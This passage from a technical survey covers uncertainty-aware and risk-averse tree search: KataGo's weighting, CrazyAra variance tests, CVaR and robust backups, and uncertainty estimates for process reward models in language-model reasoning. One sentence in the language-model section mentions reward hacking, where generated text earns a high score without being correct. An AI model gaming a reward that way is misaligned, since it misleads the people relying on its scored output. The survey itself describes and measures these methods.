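Weighting pulls the value towards the scores with the least uncertainty, whether they are high or low. In the middle row it raises the value, so it isn't a pessimistic backup. In the bottom row it leaves the value unchanged, because only differences in uncertainty within a subtree affect the result. Move B, which scores 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20 at every leaf, would keep its 0.70, and the program would still play it.

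The weights are also hard to justify when the leaves are different positions. Giving more weight to the more reliable estimate makes sense when both estimates are of the same quantity, but different positions have different true values, and the program will choose between them. If one leaf is a promising attack and the other is a dull retreat, a low weight on the attack moves the average toward the retreat's value, even if the program would play the attack.

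KataGo's developers estimate that all the search changes in version 1.9.0 together added about 75 Elo with the latest networks, but the notes don't give a separate figure for weighting. A later version shows users who analyse games the weight of each move and the network's estimates of its own error.

Růžička set out to bring the method to CrazyAra, an open-source engine for chess and for crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. His plan was to add an output to the network that predicts the square of its own error. Since nobody knows a position's true value, he defined the error as the gap between the network's value and a weighted average of search values from the same position and the later positions of the game:

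target = (v − (1/6) · [m₀ + (5/6)·m₁ + (5/6)²·m₂ + …])²

Here v is the network's value and mⱼ is the search's value j moves later. The first four positions carry about half the weight. Růžička took the factor 5/6 from KataGo. He ran out of time before training the network, so he never tested weighted evaluations in play. His thesis gives no formula for turning the predicted error into a weight.

Růžička did compare the existing network's values with those of a 400-node search over more than 500 files of at least 1,000 human crazyhouse games each. The average gap was 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.34. CrazyAra scores a loss as −1 and a win as 1, so a typical gap was about a quarter of the scale. He considered this promising. The comparison shows that the network's values often differ from those of its own search, but not whether a network could predict where they differ.

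For a pessimistic search, another limitation of the target is that it measures only errors that a few hundred nodes of search, or a few more moves, would reveal. For move B, the network and every search below it give 0.70, so the target is zero and the network would learn to predict zero uncertainty.

### Variance in CrazyAra's selection rule

The playing results in Růžička's thesis concern a different change, in which he added the spread of the scores below a move to the selection rule. The version he tested most thoroughly picks the move with the highest value of

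Q(a) + U(a) + 0.5 · var(a)

where U is the usual PUCT exploration bonus and var is the variance of the scores. The idea is that when the lines below a move disagree, the move deserves a closer look. The added term is a bonus, so this is optimism about varied lines. It also measures disagreement among scores, which can come from sharp tactics that the network understands perfectly.

The modified engine lost all six matches against the original, at 200, 400 and 800 nodes per move in both chess and crazyhouse. Each chess match had 1,228 games, and each crazyhouse match had 1,382. The smallest deficit was 5.9 Elo (±17.4), in chess with 200 nodes, which is within the margin of error. The largest was 35.8 Elo (±15.9), in chess with 800 nodes, equivalent to the original engine scoring 55%. The deficit tended to grow with the number of nodes. Engine crashes counted as losses, and without the abandoned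 games the modified engine would have won the 200-node chess match by 517.5 to 503.5. Růžička thought it fairer to count the crashes because most happened in positions that were already lost.

KataGo's approach, which multiplies the exploration bonus by the standard deviation, did much worse in CrazyAra, rating between −217 and −1,079 Elo in tournaments against the other versions. Růžička observed a typical variance of about 0.05 after two visits, or a standard deviation of 0.22. Multiplying by 0.22 cuts the exploration bonus by nearly four-fifths, and a starting value of zero would remove it completely until a move's second visit. This version may have failed because it explored far too little, so its results don't show whether using the variance is a good idea.

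In Růžička's preliminary test on a bandit problem with 50 slot machines, a variance-based rule earned more than the standard one in all 100 repetitions. Each payout was an independent draw, and the spread measured noise that more plays would average out. In a chess tree, much of the spread comes from real differences between moves, which more visits don't average out. Růžička also reports that the developers of Leela Chess Zero tried several ways of using variance and abandoned them all. He suggests that an engine might do better by exploring less where the variance is high, but he did not test this.

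## Backing up the worst outcomes: quantiles, CVaR and worst-case models

Růžička's engine gave a bonus to moves with varied results. A planner that has to avoid disasters must do the opposite and mark a move down when some of its results are very bad. Several tree searches do this, mostly for problems where chance affects the outcome, such as driving, gambling or walking near a cliff in the wind. The value they give a move depends heavily on its bad results, not only on its average result.

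### Three ways to mark down a gamble

Suppose a move's return varies from run to run. Three common measures give it a lower value than its mean:

- A variance penalty takes the mean and subtracts k times the variance or the standard deviation.
- A quantile is the smallest value that the return stays at or below in at least a fraction τ of runs.
- CVaR is the mean of the worst fraction τ of runs.

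CVaR is the sum of the worst outcomes, each weighted by its probability, divided by τ. The sum runs from the worst outcome upward until the probabilities total τ, using only part of the last outcome's probability if necessary. At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, compare an action that always pays 5 with one that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. The measures rate them as follows:

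| Measure | Always 5 | 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 5 | 2.5 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.75 | 5 | 10 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.75 | 5 | 3.33 |

In the last row, the worst three-quarters of the gamble's runs consist of all the zeros and half the tens, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 3.33.

A variance penalty also counts unusually high returns against an action. An action that returns 5 or 25 with equal chance has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. With k = 1.5 its penalised value is 0, so it ranks below an action that always returns 5, even though it never returns less than 5. A quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. If an action returns 5 but has a 1% chance of returning −1,000, its 5% quantile is still 5, while its 5% CVaR is −196. However, CVaR estimates are noisier,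 because at τ = 0.05 they use only the worst 50 of every 1,000 samples.

### The worst runs and the worst steps

Once a problem has several steps, CVaR can mean two things. Static CVaR adds up the rewards of each complete run and averages the worst fraction τ of the totals. Nested CVaR applies the measure at every step, to a future that the same measure has already marked down. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) defines it as

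CVaR[R₀ + γ · CVaR[R₁ + γ · CVaR[R₂ + …]]]

where R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of successive steps.

Suppose two fair coins each pay 1 for heads, and τ is 0.5. The total is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. The worst half of the runs therefore averages 0.5, which is the static CVaR. The nested calculation starts with the second coin, whose worst half is tails, so its value is 0. The first coin's worst half is also tails, so the nested CVaR is 0. With ten coins, the static value rises to 3.77, but the nested value is still 0 because the calculation counts only tails at every flip.

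The nested measure can therefore be extremely cautious. In a decision tree from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent optimizing nested CVaR at τ = 0.1 accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that nested values are harder to interpret because they don't correspond to any simple fraction of runs.

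Tree search still tends to use the nested form because its backup needs only the values of the next positions. Static CVaR also depends on what has already happened, and it can lead a planner to abandon its own plan. Suppose a first coin pays 10 or nothing, and the planner then chooses between a certain 5 and a second coin that pays 12 or nothing. With τ = 0.5, the best plan by static CVaR is to take the 5 after winning the first flip and to flip the second coin after losing. The worst half of the runs are then the ones that lost the first flip, and they average 6. Taking the 5 in both cases would lower that average to 5.

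If the first coin comes up tails and the planner recalculates CVaR with τ = 0.5, flipping again is worth 0 and the certain payment is worth 5, so it abandons its original plan and takes the 5. To keep to that plan, it would have to raise τ to 1 after tails, because all the outcomes still possible belong to the worst half of the original runs. A planner that uses nested CVaR plans to take the 5 from the start. It never departs from its earlier plan, but in this example that consistency lowers the static CVaR by one point.

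### How CATSO and PATSO search

Trinh and colleagues built two searches for nested CVaR, called CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) and PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism). Both store a single number at each position and a whole distribution at each edge. One simulation runs as follows:

1. At each position, the search draws a random distribution for every move, guided by the results stored on that edge. It computes the CVaR of each draw, adds an exploration bonus and follows the move with the highest total.
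2. The simulator returns a reward and a next position. This repeats until the search reaches a new position, where a rollout estimates the rest of the return.
3. On the way back up, each edge on the path receives one new result, which is the reward plus γ times the current value of the next position.
4. Each position on the path gets a new value, the average of its moves' CVaRs weighted by visits.

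At the end, the program plays the root move whose stored distribution has the highest CVaR.

The random draw in step 1 is a form of Thompson sampling. Suppose an edge has returned 0 four times and 10 six times, and τ is 0.5. The stored distribution has a CVaR of (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 2. A draw might put the probability of 0 at 0.3, which gives a CVaR of 4, or at 0.5, which gives 0. The draws vary less as results accumulate. The bonus is

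C · N^(1/4) / √N(a)

where the symbols mean the same as in UCT. A move with 10 of 100 visits gets a bonus of exactly C. So the exploration is optimistic even though the values are pessimistic.

CATSO stores a distribution on a fixed grid of values and counts each result at the nearest grid point. PATSO keeps the results themselves, and when it runs out of space it merges the two closest into their weighted average. Both can represent a small chance of disaster alongside a cluster of ordinary results, which the normal distributions in Dam and colleagues' W-MCTS cannot.

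Averaging the actions' CVaRs in step 4 gives a different result from pooling their returns and taking the CVaR of the pool. Suppose half the visits go to the action that always returns 5 and half to the one that returns 10 or 0. At τ = 0.25, the two CVaRs average 2.5, but the pool's CVaR is 0. Pooling would treat the planner's choice of action as if it were random. The average moves towards 5, the better action's CVaR, as visits concentrate on that action.

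### The error bound

Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the root's estimated value and its true nested CVaR is at most a constant times n^(−1/2) after n simulations. Four times as many simulations therefore halve the bound, the same rate as for the best results on ordinary MCTS. The proof has three steps:

- At a single position, the wrong moves get a number of visits that grows only like √n. Their share of the average therefore shrinks like √n / n = n^(−1/2).
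- If the values of all the next positions converge, the distribution on the edge above them converges too, and so does its CVaR.
- The argument starts at the rollouts and repeats these two steps up to the root.

The theorem assumes a tree of fixed depth, bounded rewards, a finite number of possible next positions after each move, and a single best move at every position. It also assumes that the rollout estimates at the bottom converge at the same rate. CATSO's grid adds an error proportional to the grid spacing divided by τ, and PATSO's merging adds a similar error. At τ = 0.05, dividing by τ multiplies a rounding error by up to 20.

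The experiments don't quite match the theory, because they used a version of CATSO whose grid stretches as new results arrive, which Trinh and colleagues treat as a heuristic, and a version of PATSO that merges results. The theorem bounds the error in the root's value. Trinh and colleagues call this error "simple regret", a term that usually refers to the loss from the move the program finally plays. An accurate root value doesn't guarantee a good move, and in one of their experiments the accuracy of the value didn't match the quality of the move.

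### Tail returns and catastrophes

The tests used five small planning problems, each with a safe option and a risky one:

- Two-Level Risky Treasure offers a certain 2 or a risky branch. After a noisy hint, the agent in the risky branch can give up for −1 or go on, which pays 500 with a probability of 0.4 and −10 otherwise.
- Autonomous Vehicle is a road map where a highway square costs 1, 2 or 10 and a lane square always costs 4.
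- Risky Shortcut has a short path along a cliff, where wind has a 2% chance of blowing the agent off in certain squares.
- Betting Game is a series of six bets, each a chosen fraction of the agent's money.
- Guarded Maze has a short route past a guard, who may impose a large penalty.

Trinh and colleagues ran each algorithm with 50 random seeds and 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, then tested each recommendation in 200 further runs. The tail return is the average of the worst 5% of runs for the vehicle and the shortcut, and of the worst 25% for the others. Catastrophes are averages per 200 runs:

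| Environment | Tail return: UCT | CATSO | PATSO | Catastrophes: UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky Shortcut | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting Game | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded Maze | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

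CATSO showed no clear improvement over UCT in Autonomous Vehicle. Its tail return was within the noise of UCT's, and it had slightly more catastrophes. However, its estimate of the root's value was the most accurate, with an error of 1.4 compared with PATSO's 5.1. PATSO found a safer route, probably by keeping to lanes, since seven lane squares give a total penalty of exactly 28. In the Betting Game, PATSO's improvement was small compared with the variation between seeds, and CATSO's results varied even more, with a standard deviation of 5.6.

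The treasure problem shows how much expected reward this caution can sacrifice. Going on yields 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194 on average, even without using the hint, but CATSO and PATSO take the 2. Few people would want a planner to make that choice, although it is correct at τ = 0.25 because the risky branch fails more than a quarter of the time.

All three baselines, UCT and versions with maximum and power-mean backups, maximise the average return. Trinh and colleagues designed the problems to separate this aim from doing well on the tail, so it isn't surprising that searches designed for the tail beat the baselines there. A comparison with another risk-averse search would be a better test of the value of storing distributions. Trinh and colleagues also selected τ from four values during tuning, separately for each environment, so the tuning affected the performance measure as well as the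 algorithms.

### Limiting the tail of a cost

Some problems have a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep down, such as speed and collisions. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, maximise the average reward on condition that the CVaR of the total cost stays below a limit. For a cost, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. Their algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, selects the move with the highest value of

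Q(a) + β_R · g − λ · (CVaR(a) + β_C · g − B), with g = √(ln N / (1 + N(a)))

Here Q(a) is the average reward, CVaR(a) is the estimated tail cost, B is what remains of the cost limit, and β_R and β_C are constants. The multiplier λ sets how heavily the search penalizes risk. After each simulation, the search raises λ if the estimated tail cost is above B and lowers it if the cost is below B, but never below 0. Suppose one move has an average reward of 0.60 and a tail cost of 0.50, and another has 0.50 and 0.20. Ignoring exploration, the search selects the first move until λ exceeds 1/3.

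The second term with g raises the estimated cost of moves with few visits, so it discourages exploration, although Zhang and colleagues describe both terms with g as exploration bonuses. The two terms sum to (β_R − λβ_C) · g. The proofs set both constants to √2, so the sum is a penalty when λ exceeds 1, and the search then avoids moves it has hardly tried.

The safety guarantee requires a great many simulations. It promises that the true tail cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if the estimated tail cost is within the limit and every internal node has at least

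4 · ln(2/δ) / (τ²ε²)

visits, in the case of a single cost. For the worst 10% of outcomes, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 148,000 visits per node. The proof also treats the results at a node as independent draws from one distribution. In a real search they drift as the search changes its choices further down, a problem that takes up much of Trinh and colleagues' analysis.

The second algorithm, Wasserstein-MCTS, protects against errors in the estimated distribution. It considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the estimate and uses the highest tail cost among them. Zhang and colleagues show that this cost is at most

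CVaR(a) + ε₀ / (τ√N)

where ε₀ is a constant the user sets. They present the extra term as an allowance for epistemic uncertainty in a learned model. But it shrinks with every visit to the node, so it covers only sampling error.

The term also depends on visits to the position, not to the individual move, so it is the same for every move at a node and can't change their order in the selection rule. It can still have an effect by raising λ. The accompanying guarantee is weak for small ε₀, and a 95% guarantee requires ε₀ to be at least 1.36. With costs between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the extra term after 100 visits would then be 1.36, which is larger than the entire cost range.

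### Results in simulated traffic

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms in four driving scenarios, with 30 runs each. On the highway, the averages for the five tree searches were:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Tail cost (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
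| Wasserstein-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

The ranking was the same at an intersection, at a roundabout and on a racetrack. Unlike Trinh and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also compared their two new algorithms with other methods designed for safety, and both algorithms beat all of them.

It is odd, though, that the safest algorithm also earned the most reward. A limit on cost can only rule plans out, so it can't raise the best achievable reward, and ordinary MCTS already optimizes only for reward. The explanation may be that these tests contain almost no trade-off between reward and cost for a constraint to manage. The two add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 28 combinations of algorithm and scenario, so when one is lower, the other is higher by nearly the same amount.

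The limit of 4 over a 20-step drive, or 0.2 per step, is also hard to compare with the results. If the reported tail costs are averages per step, even the lowest exceeds the limit, but if they are totals, ordinary MCTS is well below it.

In a simpler test on a grid with hazardous squares, both algorithms brought the tail cost below the limit within 2,000 episodes, while ordinary MCTS never did. This is better evidence that the constraint works, at least where the agent can go around the hazards.

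### Applying a utility to the whole return

In *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021) represent the user's attitude to risk with a utility function. Their search algorithm, DMCTS, looks for the plan with the highest average utility. It applies the function to the return of the whole episode, which is the reward the agent has already received plus the reward from the rest of the simulation.

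Past earnings can change the right choice. Suppose a total of at least 10 has a utility of 1, anything less has a utility of 0, and the agent must choose between a certain 5 and a coin flip for 10 or nothing. If the agent has earned nothing, the certain 5 has a utility of 0 and the coin flip has an average utility of 0.5. If it already has 5, the certain 5 always reaches the target, while the coin flip reaches it half the time. A search that considers only future returns treats both situations the same. Including past earnings lets the search distinguish them, and its plans stay consistent because it still averages utilities in the ordinary way.

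There is a close link to static CVaR, through a formula that Zhang and colleagues use for costs. For returns X it becomes

CVaR(X) = the largest value, over all v, of v − (average of max(v − X, 0)) / τ

For the gamble on 10 or 0 with τ = 0.75, the best v is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 5 / 0.75 = 3.33. With v fixed, the formula is the average of a utility that starts at v and loses 1/τ for each point the outcome falls below v. DMCTS could in principle optimise static CVaR this way once the right v is found, but Hayes and colleagues did not try it.

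DMCTS gets all its caution from its utility function, not from the distribution it stores at each node. That distribution is a set of running averages, and the search adds each new utility to each average with probability one half. The averages therefore differ a little, and their spread reflects sampling error. To explore, the search picks one average at random for each move and follows the move whose picked average is highest. When the agent finally acts, it can ignore the spread and take the move with the best overall average.

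In an investment problem, an agent could put €0 to €3 into a stock at each step. The utility of a return r was 1 − e^(−r), which penalises losses much more than it rewards gains. An equal chance of winning or losing €1 has an average utility of −0.54, compared with 0 for not investing. DMCTS settled on investing nothing after about 400 episodes, while Q-learning, a standard method that learns average returns, never became stable. Since the best policy was to invest nothing, the result doesn't show whether DMCTS can weigh a risk that is sometimes worth taking.

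The Fishwood problem is more demanding. An agent has 13 steps to collect fish at a river and wood in a forest, and each fish needs two pieces of wood to cook. DMCTS beat a policy-gradient method designed for this kind of utility. It also beat C51, which never learned a consistent policy. C51 learns a distribution of future returns but does not account for what the agent has already collected.

### Planning against the worst model

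CVaR is also a worst-case mean, the lowest that an adversary can produce when it may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/τ. With τ = 0.75, the adversary can raise the probability of the 0 in the gamble on 10 or 0 from 1/2 to 2/3, which lowers the mean to 3.33. Robust planning also assumes an adversary, but lets the designer decide which changes to allow.

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, build this into a search called Robust-Power-UCT. They are concerned with simulators that differ from the real world. For each move, the search estimates the probabilities of the rewards and next positions from its own simulations. It then considers every distribution within a distance ρ of those estimates, with separate budgets for rewards and for transitions. The backup is

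Q(a) = lowest average reward in the set + γ · lowest average next value in the set

Suppose a move leads to a position worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 otherwise. If the adversary's budget allows it to shift 0.2 of the probability, the move's worst-case value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The budget limits the distance between the original and shifted probabilities, and different measures of distance, such as total variation, chi-squared and Wasserstein, allow different shifts. A position's value is the power mean of its moves' values, as in Power-UCT.

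Unlike the extra term in Wasserstein-MCTS, ρ doesn't shrink as the search continues, which is appropriate because more simulations can't correct a wrong simulator. The guarantee has the same form as CATSO's. For bounded rewards and suitable exploration constants, the expected root value approaches the worst-case value at a rate of n^(−1/2). The guarantee doesn't cover a real environment outside the set. The worst case also covers only the moves in the tree, since ordinary rollouts supply the leaf values.

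The experiments varied only the transitions, with ρ = 0.5 and 100 random seeds. On Frozen Lake, the agent planned with one probability of slipping and then acted with another. These are the success rates after planning for a slip probability of 0.3:

| Method | Actual slip 0.1 | 0.3 (as planned) | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without robustness | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
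| Chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The Wasserstein and chi-squared versions did far better everywhere, while total variation hardly helped. But in the middle column, the simulator used for planning matches the real environment, so a search that had found the best plan for the simulator couldn't lose to one that plans for something else. The ordinary search must have been far from the optimum, so part of the improvement comes from better search rather than protection against a wrong model. Dam and colleagues suggest that conservative plans may be more reliable.

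The same question arises in the Gambler's Problem, where an agent bets its way towards a target sum. When the non-robust search planned for favourable odds, it made large bets and did badly if the real odds were worse. The robust versions made smaller bets, which also give a better chance of reaching the target when the odds are favourable, at least if time doesn't matter.

The third test, on when to exercise a stock option, shows the trade-off more clearly. The ordinary search planned for a 50% chance that the price would rise at each step, and its return dropped from about 5 to nearly 0 when the real chance was 80%. The robust versions had somewhat lower returns under good conditions but stayed steady across the whole range.

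### No tail in a deterministic game

All of these methods depend on a move having more than one possible result, but a move in chess or Go has only one. If a deterministic neural network evaluates the positions, each edge leads to one successor with one value.

In this case, the nested CVaR target equals the ordinary target for every τ. A leaf has a single score, so the mean of its worst fraction τ is that score. One level up, the edge's distribution consists of one number, the reward plus γ times the next position's value, so its CVaR is that number. The position takes the value of its best move or, in a two-player game, of the opponent's best reply, which is the ordinary rule. The same holds at every level. Move B from the earlier example keeps its 0.70 and move A keeps its 0.55. The search therefore still plays B, because nested CVaR guards against chance and not against an evaluator's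 mistake about a position.

A finite search deviates from this slightly because an edge in CATSO also keeps results from earlier in the search, when the next position had a different value. Suppose the first 20 results on an edge were 0.30 and the next 80 were 0.70, because the search found a better continuation. At τ = 0.25, the CVaR is (20 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.70) / 25 = 0.38. After 1,000 visits, with the other 980 results at 0.70, it rises to 0.67. CVaR therefore temporarily penalizes moves whose values have changed during the search, but not Move B, which has scored 0.70 throughout.

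Random playouts give varied scores, but CVaR adds nothing useful when the only results are win and loss. At τ = 0.5, a position that wins 70% of playouts has a CVaR of 0.40, and one that wins 55% has 0.10. This is the same order as ranking by win rate, except that every position winning half its playouts or fewer gets 0, so the search cannot rank them against each other.

A robust backup has no additional information to use. The search has values only for next positions it has seen, so with a single successor the adversary cannot shift probability to a worse one. An ambiguity set around the scores themselves does lower them, but a fixed budget ρ is the same for every position. With total variation, ρ = 0.2 and a lowest possible score of 0, B drops from 0.70 to 0.56 and A from 0.55 to 0.44, so B still ranks higher. To change the order, ρ would have to be larger for positions where the evaluator's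 epistemic uncertainty is higher, and the search would need an estimate of that uncertainty to set it.

Trinh and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover neural evaluators, and they expect errors in the evaluator to interact with the stored distributions and the CVaR backup. Using a network that predicts a whole distribution of returns doesn't remove this problem, because the network learns how much results varied in its training data and can be as wrong about the distribution as about the mean.

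### A distribution over evaluators

CVaR can respond to ignorance if the distribution ranges over evaluators instead of outcomes. Suppose an ensemble of five networks scores the two moves:

| Move | Scores | Mean | CVaR, τ = 0.6 | CVaR, τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

At τ = 0.4, the value is the mean of the two lowest scores, and A scores slightly higher than B. At τ = 0.6, the search still plays B. This makes CVaR an alternative to subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation, but with CVaR, high scores from optimistic networks don't increase the penalty.

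The search has to carry five separate values up the tree, one per network, to preserve differences between the networks' estimates for a branch as a whole. If it picked one network at random for each new position, those differences would largely average out over a big branch, as independent errors do.

The result also depends on whether the risk measure is applied once to the total reward (static) or again at each step (nested). Suppose a plan has two steps and two learned models are equally likely to be right. One predicts rewards of 1 and then 0, the other 0 and then 1. The total is 1 whichever model is right, so the static CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 1. A nested calculation that picks the worse model separately at each step gets 0 both times, for a total of 0, which neither model predicts. This treats the steps as independent, like coin flips, but whichever model is right at the first step is also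 right at the second.

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) nevertheless uses a nested measure for epistemic uncertainty, because such a measure keeps plans consistent as new information arrives. This reasoning fits an agent that learns about its environment between decisions. A game program normally learns nothing about its networks during a game, so the extra caution is less justified there.

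Either way, CVaR subtracts nothing when all the networks agree.

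## Uncertain value models in language-model search

A language model can search for the answer to a maths problem by writing several possible next steps and using an evaluator to choose among them. The evaluator is usually another neural network, and the steps it scores may be quite unlike its training data. Several research groups have therefore added uncertainty estimates to this kind of search, using them to guide exploration or direct computation. None of the searches described below lowers a step's score because the evaluator's estimate is uncertain.

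### Reasoning steps as a tree

The root of the tree is the question. Each edge adds one step, often a line of text, and each node holds the question and all the steps so far. The tree branches because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can continue the same partial solution in different ways.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, typically between 0 and 1. It learns from solutions whose steps are labelled good or bad. People provide some of these labels, but the steps used to train Math-Shepherd, a widely used PRM, were labelled by how often their continuations reached the known correct answer. PRMs overlap with value models, which predict how likely a partial solution is to end well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used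 it to score blocks of text, which avoids the need to define a step.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-Wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* warns that process reward models (PRMs) are prone to reward hacking, in which text earns a high score without being correct. It proposes a way to measure a PRM's uncertainty, but uses it to check finished steps rather than to guide a tree search.

Many of these searches use beam search instead of MCTS. Beam search holds N candidates at each step, keeps the N/B with the highest scores, and writes B continuations of each. With N = 16 and B = 4, it keeps four candidates and writes four continuations of each. It never returns to a dropped candidate, and it doesn't carry scores back up the tree, so a pessimistic penalty could only change the ranking. Maximisation bias affects every ranking, and beam search doesn't average over later positions, which would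 reduce the bias.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares MCTS with beam search, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, and a PRM. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, MCTS solved 63% and beam search 59%, but MCTS generated about twice as much text.

### Drawing a score from Ensemble++

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, report that value-guided search loses its advantage as the number of samples grows, and eventually does worse than generating solutions without any search. They blame value models that become unreliable on unfamiliar reasoning, much as Hallak and colleagues blamed rarely tried actions in Atari.

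Their remedy combines step-level beam search with a value model that uses Ensemble++ to return a distribution. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) introduced this method to make Thompson sampling computationally practical with large networks. Ensemble++ adds several small components to one network instead of training many separate networks. For each draw, it multiplies the components' outputs by random numbers and adds the results to the mean score. For example, suppose the mean is 0.70, three components return 0.10, −0.05 and 0.15, and the random multipliers are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The drawn scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.15²), or about 0.19.

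The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which candidates to keep, so an uncertain candidate is kept only some of the time. If the scores of the earlier moves A (0.55, uncertainty 0.05) and B (0.70, uncertainty 0.20) are normally distributed, ordinary ranking always picks B, a lower bound with k above 1 always picks A, and Thompson sampling picks B about 77% of the time. If B's score were only 0.50, Thompson sampling would still pick it about 40% of the time.

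With many candidates, the random draws act more like a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose ten candidates all score 0.55, nine with an uncertainty of 0.05 and one with 0.20. The most uncertain candidate gets the highest draw about 36% of the time because its draws vary most.

The February 2025 version of the paper tests the method only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so its results don't show how well the value model works on other kinds of problems. Random selection suits a search that keeps several candidates, because it spreads them over different lines of reasoning. If a search keeps only one candidate, a random draw can discard the best one. The same is true when a game program has to choose a single move.

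Because Yu and colleagues draw scores at random instead of lowering them, any gain from their method is evidence for exploration, not for pessimism.

### Scoring doubtful steps again

In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues first looked for evidence that process reward models (PRMs) are unreliable on unfamiliar text. They paired two PRMs with two language models and ran beam search on 50 problems from MATH-500.

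They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. If it stays on afterwards, the PRM's score for the same step varies from run to run, and the spread of those scores is the uncertainty estimate.

When the solutions came from a language model unlike the source of the PRM's training data, the scores varied more and the search was less accurate. The variation is more direct evidence than the accuracy, which also depends on how good each language model and PRM is in general.

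In one case, the process reward model (PRM) gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The variances were 0.032 and 0.001, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03. Scoring each step by its mean minus k standard deviations would rank the correct step higher for any k above about 0.61. With k = 1, the scores would be 0.73 for the correct step and 0.67 for the wrong one.

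But Song and colleagues also show a correct step in unusual wording that got a low score and a high variance. A penalty would make that mistake worse. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search (UATS), responds to both cases by scoring promising but doubtful steps again:

1. It scores each candidate seven times with dropout and records the average and the variance.
2. It treats a candidate as uncertain if the spread exceeds a threshold of 0.003, which makes sense for the example above only as a variance.
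3. It adds a bonus of 0.3 · √(2 ln t / K) to the average of each uncertain candidate, where t is the step number and K is the number of scores so far. If the total is no more than 0.04 below the best average among the other candidates, it scores the candidate again.
4. It divides the next continuations among the candidates in proportion to e^(average/0.2).

The bonus depends on how many times the PRM has scored the step, not on how much the scores disagree. At the fifth step, when each candidate has seven scores, the bonus is 0.20 for all of them. An uncertain candidate would then qualify for more scoring with an average as low as 0.52 if the best of the others averaged 0.76.

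Step 4 does not use the variance. If 0.85 and 0.76 are the two steps' averages under dropout, the wrong step gets 61% of the continuations and the correct one 39%. Scoring the wrong step another twenty times would measure its average more precisely, but wouldn't bring that average closer to the step's true value. Rescoring helps only where the first seven scores were misleading by chance.

A second version replaces the fixed settings with a small network, the controller. At each step, the controller takes as input the depth, the remaining budget, and statistics about the scores and uncertainties. It then sets both budgets, the uncertainty threshold, the margin in step 3, and how strongly each allocation favours high scores. It first learns to copy the fixed rules, then trains by reinforcement learning on problems from the MATH training set, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a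 small penalty for computation.

### The argument about linear and sublinear losses

Song and colleagues support the method with two theoretical results. In the first, the search ranks candidates by a single PRM score. At each of T steps, an unfamiliar candidate appears with probability ε. The search then picks wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong pick lowers the chance of final success by at least Δ. The expected loss is at least

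T · ε · ρ · Δ

With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, the loss over ten steps is at least 0.06. The loss grows linearly with T, but this follows almost directly from assuming a minimum loss for every wrong pick. That assumption can't hold for arbitrarily long solutions, because the chance of success can't fall below zero.

In the second result, the search averages the scores of K_t independently drawn versions of the PRM at step t and adds √(2 ln t / K_t). Apart from a constant, the expected loss is at most

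2ε · Σ √(2 ln t / K_t)

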